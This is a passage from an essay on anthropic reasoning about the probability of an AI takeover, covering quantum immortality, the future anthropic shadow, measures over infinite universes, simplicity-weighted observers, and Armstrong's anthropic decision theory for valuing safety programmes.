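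However, neither decision requires quantum immortality. An investor can spend her profits only if she is alive, so even someone who expects to die should choose long-term investments based on the cases in which she lives. In 93% of those, the pessimists were wrong. Her estimate of the danger is still about 89%, and she should use that estimate to decide how hard to work on preventing it.

In the journal version of the puzzle, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who is pessimistic about AI and believes in quantum immortality has to reject "or go beyond" simple Bayesian reasoning. I think the puzzle is better seen as a reason to doubt quantum immortality, since the ordinary calculation works without that assumption.

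### Looking for signs of future survival

Miller and Turchin consider three responses to the puzzle. A believer could stop estimating probabilities, accept that she can predict digits of π, or expect to see events that will help her survive. They call the third option the future anthropic shadow, and they take it seriously because they find the other two unsatisfactory. Their main example is a war over Taiwan, which could delay dangerous AI by destroying the factories that make most advanced chips. A person who is going to survive should perhaps expect to see such a war, or at least rising tension and chip shortages.

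The original anthropic shadow concerned disasters missing from the past, whereas this version is supposed to change what we should expect to see now. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* applies the same idea to the period up to the early 2030s and suggests either a war over Taiwan or a bioterrorist attack that involves AI and turns people everywhere against it.

Suppose there are a thousand branches, and war breaks out in 100 of them. Humanity survives AI in 90 of the 100 branches with a war and in 450 of the 900 without one. Historians in the surviving branches will find a war in 90 of 540 histories, or about 17%. But people living before the outcome see a war in 10% of branches, because those who will die are observers too. Both SSA and SIA count them, as long as the reference class includes them. So a person should put the chance of war at 10%, unless she knows that she will survive.

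A commenter made a similar point with a genie who truthfully tells a trader that she will become immortal. She should then buy shares that pay out if there is a war over Taiwan, provided that a war would improve her chances of immortality. Believing in quantum immortality amounts to believing the genie, so all the evidence for the future shadow has to come from the evidence for quantum immortality. Seeing a war would only weakly support either.

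Turchin wants to go further and say that a person is more likely to be *born* into a world where survival is easy. He says this requires the weight of her future to somehow affect where she finds herself now. It might do so if she were chosen at random from whole lives instead of from people or moments, since longer lives would then count for more. He admits that he and Miller haven't shown that it works this way. The post also mentions, as evidence against a chip shortage, that Nvidia seemed likely to make three million of its leading AI chips in 2024.

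There are good reasons to doubt quantum immortality. A participant in *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* notes that a person's furniture could turn into a hungry tiger through an extremely unlikely quantum accident. Branches where this happens have tiny weight and deserve correspondingly little attention, and the same should hold for branches where she survives almost certain death. *The map of quantum big world immortality* reports an argument by the physicist Jacques Mallah that the measure of a person's consciousness falls when she goes through something that will probably kill her.

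Turchin replies that an observer's measure is always falling, because her history keeps dividing into branches. But ordinary branching only spreads that measure among people who all remember being her, whereas death removes some of it. And if most of her experience lay in an endless future, it would be surprising for her to find herself at an ordinary human age.

A commenter added that death shouldn't be a special case. Someone who has never received a fedora could equally suppose that she will only experience branches in which nobody gives her one. Another pointed out that a believer in quantum immortality should accept any bet that kills her painlessly when she loses, and would soon disappear from almost every branch. Turchin agreed that this would be a bad policy, but he thinks people who reject quantum immortality must also accept unwelcome conclusions, such as that a perfect copy of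 a person would not be her.

Even someone who accepted all of it could not conclude that AIs won't take over. A follow-up post, *Quantum Immortality and AI Risk* (2025), considers branches in which the AI kills everyone except one person. She might be living in the ruins, or the AI might be keeping her for experiments or to bargain with aliens. Greenblatt's figures give a 35% chance of takeover and a roughly even chance that any particular person survives one. On those figures, someone who knew that she would survive should lower her credence in takeover from 35% to 21%.

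## Infinite universes and the choice of measure

Every calculation so far has compared finite numbers of people, but the universe may well be infinite. It would then contain infinitely many people in our position whose AIs will take over and infinitely many whose AIs won't, so we couldn't calculate the share whose AIs will take over by dividing one number by another.

Space might go on forever. Inflation, the burst of rapid expansion discussed earlier, could also produce infinitely many universes. In *Eternal inflation and its implications*, the physicist Guth argues that once inflation starts, it almost always continues somewhere. In his simplified picture, a stretch of inflating space triples in length, and a third of it becomes an ordinary universe (a "pocket universe"). Each remaining third is as long as the original stretch and keeps inflating, so the process repeats without end.

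### One set of universes, two answers

Suppose infinitely many universes each contain one civilization like ours. AIs take over in universes T1, T2, T3 and so on, but not in the others, S1, S2, S3 and so on.

| Order of the list | Takeovers in the first 300 | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| T1, S1, T2, S2, T3, S3, … | 150 | 1/2 |
| T1, S1, S2, T2, S3, S4, … | 100 | 1/3 |

Both lists contain every universe exactly once. The second list uses up the safe universes twice as fast as the others, but it never runs out of them. Guth illustrates the problem with the whole numbers. In their usual order, half are odd, but in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, two thirds are. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) point out in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* that a suitable order can produce any share.

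To say what share of civilizations are taken over by their AIs, a person has to choose a measure, either over the universes or over the people in them.

### Why SIA seems to make infinity certain

SIA has a further problem when one theory implies infinitely many civilizations like ours and its rivals only finitely many. The presumptuous philosopher favoured the more populous theory by a factor of a trillion. Here the factor is infinite, so SIA raises a person's credence in the infinite theory to 1, however small it was at first.

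Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, accepts SIA and isn't troubled that it makes an infinite universe certain, since current physics suggests one anyway. Gunter also constructs a prior that avoids this certainty. It uses surreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small quantities, to make each infinite universe so improbable that SIA's infinite factor raises its probability only to a moderate level. But the prior seems to have little to recommend it apart from this result, and Gunter admits that its limits on the size of infinity are arbitrary. Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, adds that some infinities are larger than others and none is the largest, so SIA would always favour a still larger universe.

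Someone who is sure that the universe is infinite can no longer compare the number of people in her position with and without a takeover, because both numbers are infinite. Gunter instead compares densities, the number of such people per volume of space. This density is the same in the history where AIs later take over as in the one where they don't, so SIA again leaves the probability of takeover at 50%.

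### Equal weight within a growing sphere

A person can measure the density of one kind of people by drawing a sphere around any point, giving everyone inside it equal weight, and letting the sphere grow. If the share of people of that kind settles to a fixed value, she uses that value. Dorr and Arntzenius defend this method for simple cases, such as an endless chessboard of black and white houses, where someone who doesn't know the colour of her house should be 50% confident that it is black. Counting the houses in a different order can give a different answer, but only if the order makes ever longer jumps around the board.

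This measure reproduces the earlier results. Suppose that all civilizations share the same fate, and that 10¹¹ people live in each one if AIs take over and 10¹⁴ if they don't. A sphere then contains a thousand times as many people without a takeover as with one, whether it has a thousand civilizations or a billion. Under SSA, with only humans in the reference class, the probability of takeover therefore rises from 50% to 99.9%.

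The method is less convincing when the universe is lopsided. Dorr and Arntzenius imagine an endless road with a wall across it. Houses are 100 metres apart to the west of the wall and 10 kilometres apart to the east. Counting within growing spheres places 99% of the residents in the west, but adding one house on each side at a time places half of them there. If the houses were civilizations, and AIs took over only in the west, the share of civilizations taken over would be 99% by the first method and 50% by the second.

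Sometimes the share of takeovers never converges as the counted region grows. In Gunter's example, populated and empty rings alternate around a point, and each ring has as much area as everything inside it. If the rings instead alternate between civilizations that are taken over by their AIs and civilizations that aren't, the share keeps swinging between one third and two thirds. Gunter thinks our universe is unlikely to have such a structure.

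Comparing universes with different laws is harder still. If everything in one universe is half as wide, tall and deep as in another, eight times as many people fit into the same volume. Gunter suggests measuring a region's volume by how much information it can hold. This works for universes made of separate cells, but in a continuous universe even the position of one particle may take infinitely many digits to record.

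Tomasik suggests weighting pieces of the physical world equally, instead of people. A person then asks how likely a randomly chosen piece of the universe is to contain what she sees. The universe is just as large whether or not AIs take over, so the doomsday shift disappears and the probability of takeover stays at 50%. Gunter reaches a similar result by extending SSA's reference class to every experience, including any that tiny pieces of matter may have.

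But under this measure, empty space counts as evidence against a theory. If two theories predict the same people, but one predicts 10¹⁰⁰ times as much lifeless space, the measure favours the theory with the smaller universe by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Tomasik notes that the measure would also make us nearly certain that the universe will collapse, since we would be a vanishingly small part of a universe that expanded forever.

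### A cut-off in time

Spheres don't work in the spacetime of relativity, because the nearest equivalent of a four-dimensional sphere can contain infinitely many people. Cosmologists often use a cut-off in time instead, counting everything that has happened by some date and then moving the date later and later.

In a toy model from *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, one universe forms at the first step, two at the second, four at the third, and so on. Whatever the cut-off, only about half as many universes have reached eleven steps of age as have reached ten. An event that happens one step later in a universe's life therefore counts about half as much.

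Suppose that the first 10¹¹ people all live within one step, and that in the long history another 10¹¹ live in each of the next 999 steps. With each step counting half as much as the one before, the long history has a weighted population of

10¹¹ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹.

This is only twice the population of the takeover history, so SSA raises the probability of takeover to 67% instead of 99.9%.

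In Guth's version, the number of pocket universes grows by a factor of e^(10³⁷) every second, so people who live even a second after us get practically no weight. People who lived before us get far more weight than we do, but they are the same in both histories. SSA therefore leaves the probability of takeover at 50%, to more than 10³⁶ decimal places. Adding 10¹⁷ AI minds after a takeover makes no difference, because they too would live after us.

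Guth calls this overwhelming predominance of young universes the youngness paradox. It implies that no civilization in the visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours, because universes old enough to contain one are so much rarer. He finds it more plausible that the measure is wrong. Dorr and Arntzenius describe a worse consequence. Almost all observers would be minds that formed by chance in the heat just after their own Big Bang, and hardly any would measure a background temperature as low as the 2.7 kelvin we observe.

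The measure also distorts forecasts. At any cut-off, nearly all the civilizations that have reached 2026 have only just reached it. A count of the takeovers that had already happened would therefore include vastly more in 2035 than in 2036, even if the danger were the same in both years. *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) argues that cut-offs in time are logically consistent and don't require time to end, but their consistency doesn't make such a forecast believable.

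The scale-factor measure, which Dorr and Arntzenius also describe, gives a different answer because it measures time by how much space has expanded. At the present rate, the volume of space grows by only about 2% in 100 million years. If the 10¹⁴ people of the long history all live within that period, the last of them get about 2% less weight than we do, and SSA again gives 99.9%.

But this clock runs backwards wherever space contracts, as *4-volume cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2019) points out, so it needs an extra rule for such places. *New Scale Factor Measure* (2012) proposes a version that doesn't need one, and notes that observations have already ruled out several other measures. The choice of clock matters so much because the number of events grows exponentially. According to *Phenomenology of the CAH+ measure* (2011), this puts most events close to the cut-off, wherever it is.

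### Weight by squared amplitude

Quantum mechanics already has a measure. It assigns each branch a number called an amplitude, whose square is the branch's weight. If an experiment has a 90% chance of one result and a 10% chance of another, the first branch has nine times the weight of the second.

Weighting branches gives a very different result from counting them, because branches keep dividing. Suppose the number of branches doubles with every 10¹¹ births. If each branch counts once, the long history contains about 10³⁰¹ times as many people as the takeover history, and SSA makes takeover practically certain. If squared amplitude sets each branch's weight, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one whenever a branch divides. The later people together then count exactly as much as they would without branching, and SSA gives the usual 99.9%.

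*The Table of Sampling Assumptions in Anthropics*, Turchin's list of 38 rules and related ideas, suggests that if the total weight of all branches is constant, we should expect to be very early, because each branch's weight falls so fast. But the number of branches rises by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

Squared amplitude can't be used to compare people within a branch. If space is infinite, a single branch contains infinitely many civilizations that fall to AI and infinitely many that don't. Weighing them would still require a rule, such as counting only those inside a growing sphere or before a cutoff time.

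### Weight by simplicity

Another measure gives more weight to observers who are easier to describe. Its supporters call it UDASSA, short for "Universal Distribution + Absolute Self Selection Assumption", and Paul Christiano wrote about it in 2011. Imagine the shortest computer program that produces a world and then picks out one observer in it. Each extra bit in the program halves the observer's weight:

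weight = 2^(−bits for the world) × 2^(−bits to find the observer).

Picking one of N people from a numbered list takes about log₂ N bits, so each person gets roughly 1/N of the world's weight. This is why the measure resembles SSA. Picking out one person takes about 37 bits among 10¹¹ people and about 47 among 10¹⁴. The ten extra bits divide each person's weight by about a thousand, which again raises the probability of takeover from 50% to 99.9%. The measure can also handle infinitely many observers, because those who take longer to describe get less weight and the total stays finite.

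But a shorter program might find the same person by her birth rank. A rank of about 60 billion takes some 36 bits to write down, plus a few to mark where the number ends. That length doesn't depend on how many people are born after her, so her weight is the same in both histories and the probability of takeover stays at 50%.

Tomasik gives the example of a grid of zeros that contains a single 1. A program of 70 characters, or 560 bits, can find the 1 by checking every cell, and in a large enough grid, that takes fewer bits than writing down the coordinates. He also finds it odd that the measure would make a person more likely to be George Washington than the child of an obscure slave family, just because Washington is easier to pick out. Another writer objected that "president" is itself complicated to program. Tomasik replies that, even so, someone whose number is exactly a billion would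 count for more than someone with a less round number.

No computer can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, and the length depends on the programming language. LessWrong's *UDASSA* points out that the measure can differ from any other rule only by a limited factor, which depends on how complicated the other rule is. This limit helps little here, because the whole doomsday shift comes from ten bits, which is less than two characters of code at the eight bits per character that Tomasik assumes.

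### Copies, mass and computing power

A person also needs to decide how to weight observers within a universe. *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (mako yass, 2021) describes someone who learns that she is either an old, heavy brain or a set of three identical brains that run in step and control one body, as a safeguard against errors. The heavy brain has twice the mass of the three combined. The chance that she is the heavy brain is 1/4 if each physical brain counts once, 2/3 if brains count in proportion to their mass, and 1/2 if only the pattern of thought matters, since the heavy brain and the set run much the same pattern.

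The same choice arises for AIs after a takeover. Suppose AIs replace humanity and multiply to 10¹⁷, and each runs on hardware with a millionth of the mass of a human brain. If each mind counts once and the AIs belong in the reference class, SSA lowers the probability of takeover from 50% to 0.1%. If minds instead count in proportion to their mass, the AIs together count only as much as 10¹¹ people, and SSA raises the probability from 50% to 99.8%.

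The post tentatively favours mass and energy as the measure, but says they are probably not the whole answer. A commenter objected that a more efficient computer would then count for less even if it had the same experiences, and suggested counting how much information a mind processes instead.

### Comparing and averaging the measures

The table applies SSA to the two histories. It assumes even prior odds, a reference class containing only humans, and the same fate for every civilization.

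| Measure | Weight of later people | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Growing spheres | Same as ours | 99.9% |
| Equal pieces of the physical world | Makes no difference | 50% |
| Time cut-off, ordinary clock | Almost none | 50% |
| Time cut-off, expansion of space | Almost the same as ours | 99.9% |
| Each quantum branch counts once | Far more than ours | Practically 100% |
| Squared amplitude | Same as ours | 99.9% |
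| Simplicity, one of N people | Same as ours | 99.9% |
| Simplicity, birth rank | Makes no difference | 50% |

SIA gives 50% with spheres, either clock or squared amplitude, because the people in our position have the same weight in both histories.

Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging over the reasonably simple measures, with more weight for the simpler ones. A measure on which almost nobody sees what we see then ends up with almost no weight, because it makes our evidence so improbable. This is why the ordinary clock doesn't let us escape the doomsday argument. It removes the doomsday shift, but it also implies that hardly anyone would observe a universe as old and cold as ours.

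Averaging can still weaken the doomsday argument considerably, because the argument keeps its full force only if we are nearly certain about the measure. Suppose two measures fit our observations and count equally in the average, but the first gives later people full weight and the second gives them almost none. If AIs take over, the chance of being a particular early person is 1 in 10¹¹ under both measures. If they don't, it is 1 in 10¹⁴ under the first and 1 in 10¹¹ under the second. The average without a takeover is therefore about half the chance with one, so the odds in favour of takeover are 2 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1, which makes its probability 67%.

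### A fact about the world or a statement of what one cares about

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that "there is some correct measure that nature subscribes to" and that physicists have to discover it. The cosmologist Andrei Linde treats the measure as part of a theory, so that observations test the two together. The failure of the measure based on ordinary clock time supports Linde's approach, because it shows that a measure can make bad predictions.

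Dorr and Arntzenius see no need for such extra facts. They think a description of all the fields in spacetime leaves nothing further for nature to "subscribe to". They regard a measure as part of a reasonable person's prior, much like her preference for simple theories. Observations can still favour one measure over another, because they raise the probability of the combinations of theory and measure that made them likely.

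Tomasik went further in a 2015 update to his essay. He argues that after a quantum experiment with a 90% and a 10% result, a person shouldn't ask which branch she is in, because copies of her are in both, and should instead use each branch's weight to decide how much to value what happens there. The post by mako yass also treats the chance of being a certain mind and the degree to which one should care about it as basically the same quantity. But mako yass still looks for a correct theory of that quantity, because giving wonderful lives to artificial minds with almost no weight would be a terrible waste. One commenter replied that the weight is *only* a degree of caring, and that the question of which brain one is has no objective answer.

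This view makes it hard to explain how we learn anything about the weights from experiments. Suppose a laboratory repeats the 90% experiment a thousand times. If every branch counts equally, nearly all branches contain about 500 of the likelier result. If branches are weighted by squared amplitude, nearly all the weight is on branches with about 900, which is what real laboratories find. If weights only express what a person cares about, this finding can't show that she has chosen the wrong ones, because some copy of her sees every possible result. Tomasik answers that she should act as if her science is right, because the copies for whom it is right can do more good. But this answer already assumes that she cares about those copies in the usual proportions.

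The dispute affects what a probability of takeover means. Suppose one person arrives at 50% and another at 99.9% only because they use different measures. If Tegmark is right, at least one of them is mistaken about nature. If measures express what people care about, the two could agree about what happens in every universe and differ only in how much each universe matters to them. On Dorr and Arntzenius's view, neither has to be wrong about nature, but either could be unreasonable, like someone who chose a strange order for the universes just to get the share of takeovers she wanted.

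## Choosing actions without settling who is counted

If a measure can express what a person cares about, a rule for counting observers might do the same. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) asks only what a person should do, not which observer she is. She should choose the policy that has the best outcome, given that everyone in exactly her position makes the same choice. To do this, she needs to know her own values and the probability an outsider would give each world, but she doesn't need SSA or SIA.

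### A coupon for one person or two

Armstrong adds a bet to a version of Incubator in which a fair coin decides whether the machine makes one person or two identical ones. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are two people. How much should each person be willing to pay for it?

Suppose that everyone pays x. If there are two people, each gains 1 − x, and if there is only one, she loses x. Someone who wants as much total welfare as possible works out

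½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive at any price below about 67p. Someone who cares about average welfare counts the gain once instead of twice. She gets ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she pays up to 50p. The first buyer bets like a follower of SIA, who would be two-thirds confident that there are two people, and the second like a follower of SSA, although both think the coin is fair.

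Armstrong derives these prices from consistency principles. A person who existed before the coin toss could commit her later copies to a price, so they should pay what she would have wanted. The price should be the same if nobody existed before the toss. Selfish copies want different things and can't rely on such a commitment, so for them he adds the principle that people who face the same choices with the same pay-offs should choose alike.

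The most a selfish person would pay still depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose the two possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and a machine that makes only one of them is equally likely to make either. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses nothing if only Snow White exists. Her expected gain at price x is then ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she pays up to 67p. If she would count a lone Snow White as herself because they have the same mind, she pays up to 50p. Armstrong takes this as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept.

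The average also depends on who is included in it. If the buyer includes ten bystanders whom the coupon doesn't affect, the most she would pay rises from 50p to 65p, and with a hundred it rises to 66p. SSA's results depend on its reference class in the same way, but here the class is the set of people she cares about. Whether AIs belong in it then depends on whether their welfare matters, which people at least know how to argue about.

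The doomsday argument changes in the same way. Suppose the two histories contain 10¹¹ people if AIs take over and 10¹⁴ if they don't. A pound raises average welfare a thousand times as much in the smaller population, so an average utilitarian who thought takeover was 50% likely would still bet on it at a thousand to one, like someone who was 99.9% sure of it. Armstrong calls this a quirk of her preferences rather than a fear of doom. If she also cared about 10¹⁷ AIs living after a takeover, she would bet a thousand to one the other way. A total utilitarian would bet at even odds in both cases.

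Real civilizations are unlikely to be exact copies, so Armstrong extends the method to people who differ. They can act on any assumption about how their choices are related, provided that it comes true if they all believe it. Suppose that each buyer has an even chance of liking the coupon's colour, and that the coupon is worth 5p more to her if she does. At prices below 67p or above 72p, they can still all assume that they will choose alike. Between those prices the assumption could fail, because those who like the colour might buy and the others might not.

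Armstrong adds that his method can handle infinitely many observers if there is a limit to how good or bad any outcome can be. That doesn't help someone who adds up everyone's welfare, since the sum may be infinite whatever she does.

### Paying to lower the risk

Suppose a civilization can pay for a safety programme. Its future is worth 100 units if people stay in control and nothing if AIs take over. The programme may cut the chance of takeover by ten percentage points, a gain of 10 units. Two theories are equally likely: on one, nine civilizations are in exactly our position, and on the other, only ours is. The table shows the most that each civilization should pay.

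| What people value | Programme works only if there are nine | Programme works only if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Total over all civilizations | 9 | 1 |
| Average civilization | 5 | 5 |

With nine civilizations, a total utilitarian counts both the gain and the cost nine times. She is therefore keen to fund a programme that works if the crowded theory is true, and reluctant to fund one that would waste money in nine places if that theory is true. So caring about total welfare doesn't by itself make takeover a more urgent problem. If both theories had the same number of civilizations, she would pay 5 in either case.

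Values have a much larger effect through the size of the future. Suppose the first 10¹¹ people in the two histories have lives worth 1 unit each and everyone later has a life worth 2. A programme would lower the chance of takeover from 50% to 49% but make each of the eight billion people now alive worse off.

- A total utilitarian expects to gain about 2 × 10¹² units, or 250 for each person alive, which is far more than anyone has to give.
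- An average utilitarian expects to raise the average by about 0.01. She would ask each person for up to a quarter of a unit, because a sacrifice now lowers the average noticeably if AIs take over and there are no later people.
- Someone who cares only about her own survival, and thinks a takeover would kill half of everyone, gains half a percentage point. She would give up to 0.5% of what the rest of her life is worth to her.

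Their estimates of the risk are identical. Their disagreement is almost entirely about how much future people matter, and it would remain even if ours were the only civilization ever to exist.

Worlds with many copies of us may also be worlds where each copy has little influence. This is why Finnveden could set aside Grace's late filter. Earlier, SIA raised a person's credence in a gloomy theory, on which one civilization in a thousand expands, from 5% to 98%. Civilizations like ours are 840 times as common on that theory as on the hopeful one, on which 84% expand, but each is also 840 times less likely to expand. If she is deciding how to make an expanding future go better, for instance by keeping people in charge of it, the weight of each theory is its prior times the number of copies times the chance of expansion:

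gloomy theory: 5% × 840 × 0.1% = 0.042

hopeful theory: 95% × 1 × 84% = 0.798

These are in the ratio 5 to 95, so she should act as if she had never heard of Grace's argument. The cancellation fails for other decisions. If she can save lives today, or raise the chance of expansion by the same tiny amount under both theories, the gloomy theory keeps its 98% of the weight.

In Cook's model, the two kinds of weighting can favor very different worlds. Only 2.5% of civilizations expand in the world that best fits our observations. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also describes a world where a total utilitarian's choices would matter a great deal. About 90% of civilizations expand in that world, and an expanding civilization from Earth would end up with 31% of everything that light from here could ever reach. Cook assumes that people today can influence such a future, perhaps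 because an advanced AI would fix its values permanently.

He also shows that the weights depend on how civilizations treat each other. If war between them is likely enough, a total utilitarian should act as if no others will expand into our region, because wars would waste so much of what she could influence. The prospect of very profitable trade can make an average utilitarian act as if others will expand into it.

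### What others would do with our share

If other civilizations are on their way, they might use whatever resources we leave unclaimed, as they mostly do in Finnveden's model. The series of posts that includes *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* calls the general idea the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, which holds that civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity could have used, whether or not humanity claims any. The series estimates the share at 84%.

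That number comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so it depends on his prior and his assumptions about how civilizations spread. It also gives more weight to worlds with more copies of us. For someone who ignores her copies, the series finds a share of at most 50% on Cook's model and 1% on Finnveden's. Stars would also burn out while the resources went unclaimed, which might lower 84% to about 79%. But another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and claim them sooner.

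Suppose our share of the universe would be worth 100 units under human control. If humanity dies out silently, others take over 84% of it. If AIs take control and expand, they keep all of it, and their use of it counts as zero in the table.

| Value of others' use, compared with ours | Loss from silent extinction | Loss from takeover by AIs that expand |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 16 | 100 |
| Half | 58 | 100 |
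| None | 100 | 100 |
| As bad as ours is good | 184 | 100 |

The 84% estimate is therefore no reason to worry less about takeover. In the first row, it makes takeover about six times as bad as silent extinction, which favours work on AI over work on pandemics. As a commenter on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* pointed out, "paperclippers probably would become grabby", that is, expand. The series concludes that it might even be worth arranging for an AI that escapes control not to expand, since others could then use the space it would have taken.

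All this depends on what the others value. The series' guess is that they would create 95–99% as much value as we would from the same resources. The main reason given is that nobody can say in which direction they would differ from us, which is a weak basis for such a high figure. Someone who cares about friendship, music or the absence of suffering has some reason to expect more of what she values from humans, whom she knows, than from an unknown species. Finnveden makes a similar point, though he adds that civilizations' goals might converge. A critic of the series also noted that people can influence what humanity does later but not what aliens do.

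Our neighbours may also have lost control of their AIs. In an earlier example, AIs led 37.5% of expansions. If that holds for our neighbours, the 84 units they take over are worth only 52.5, and silent extinction loses 47.5 units compared with a future under human control. But surviving a pandemic doesn't guarantee such a future. If we run the same 37.5% risk, our expansion is worth 62.5 units on average, and dying out beforehand loses only 10. The objection matters mainly to someone who thinks we will handle AI better than most civilizations do.

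None of this changes what a takeover would do to people alive today. Greenblatt guessed that it would kill about half of them, or roughly four billion, and a flourishing civilization in another galaxy would not bring them back. Someone who wants to prevent takeover for their sake or her own can ignore the 84%.

### Whether bets can replace beliefs

Many philosophers think that a person's bets reveal her credences, so they have tried to settle the dispute between SSA and SIA by asking which belief loses money. But her bets also depend on how she thinks about her copies. A causal decision theorist counts only what her own choice causes, while an evidential decision theorist also counts the results of her copies' choices, because she treats her own choice as evidence of what they will choose.

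The safety programme that works only if there are nine civilizations shows the difference. Everyone in the table below wants to maximize total welfare, and the best policy, judged in advance, is to pay up to 9 for the programme.

| Credence that there are nine | Decision theory | Top price |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (SIA) | Causal | 9 |
| 90% (SIA) | Evidential | 9.88 |
| 50% (SSA, only exact copies in the class) | Causal | 5 |
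| 50% (SSA, only exact copies in the class) | Evidential | 9 |

The evidential follower of SIA counts the nine civilizations twice, once in her credence and once in her choice, so she would go ahead at a price of 9.5 even though the programme would then lose 2.5 units on average. Two of the four get the right answer, and their payments don't reveal which credence they held. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies general versions of these two pairings. *Anthropics*, a short guide by Cook, recommends either pairing over SSA with a larger reference class, which no standard decision theory can make give the right answer. But Cook would rather follow Armstrong and do without such credences.

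Joe Carlsmith, who prefers SIA, describes the same double counting in a bet on a coin, where someone who believes the probability is one in three ends up betting as if it were one in five.

A Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, makes the problem worse. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes one by the philosopher Rachael Briggs. A coin decides whether Beauty wakes once or twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. On Sunday she can take a bet that wins $15 if she wakes once and loses $15 if she wakes twice. At each waking she can take another, which loses $20 if she wakes once and wins $5 if she wakes twice. A few extra cents make each bet slightly attractive. If she follows SIA and evidential decision theory, she takes every bet and loses about $5 either way, since 15 − 20 and −15 + 5 + 5 both equal −5.

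According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), such arguments generally favour SIA's credences, though a follower of SSA may avoid this conclusion by using evidential decision theory. The paper also discusses a game by James Shaw, who argues that the SIA credence leads to the wrong choice in that game under either decision theory.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that Beauty's loss doesn't show anything wrong with her beliefs. If she can commit on Sunday to refusing the later bets, she will, because she can foresee the loss. If she can't, she has already made the Sunday bet when she wakes, and the new one is favorable given her beliefs. The essay adds that bookmakers can also exploit an evidential decision theorist who doesn't update on her position, if people who aren't in exactly the same position still choose alike.

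Its main objection is that beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on values or on decision theory. Otherwise, a person who became more selfish, or who lost confidence in evidential reasoning, would have to change her mind about how many civilizations exist. Carlsmith agrees that the questions should stay separate. Someone can demand better odds on a coin flip because a copy of her will take the same bet, and still expect the coin to have landed heads half the time. He wants to know whether the universe really holds vast numbers of people like him, and he expects to need some view on that before he can decide what to do.

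Armstrong replies that the question "how confident should she be?" has no single answer here. If everyone in the coupon example guesses that there are two people, the guess is right in half of the trials, but two-thirds of the people who make it are right. The answer depends on which kind of accuracy she wants. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) likewise argues that any rule for self-locating credences needs a stated goal and an argument that following the rule serves that goal. Carlsmith considers a related reply, that someone who cares about her copies' money should perhaps care about the accuracy of their beliefs too, but leaves it open.

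Judging policies in advance is appealing for shared decisions. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) recommends it for teams and for AI systems, which can forget what they knew or act in several places at once. A government choosing a safety policy is also making a shared decision, so it is more like a team than like Sleeping Beauty.

But Carlsmith also asks where the advance probabilities come from, and Armstrong's method doesn't supply them. The safety programme was worth 9 units only because the two theories started at even odds and the programme was known to cut the risk by ten points. If the crowded theory had started at 1%, the programme would have been worth less than 1 unit to a total utilitarian. She doesn't need to work out which of the nine civilizations is hers, but she still has to estimate how likely it is that there are nine and how likely AIs are to take over in each.
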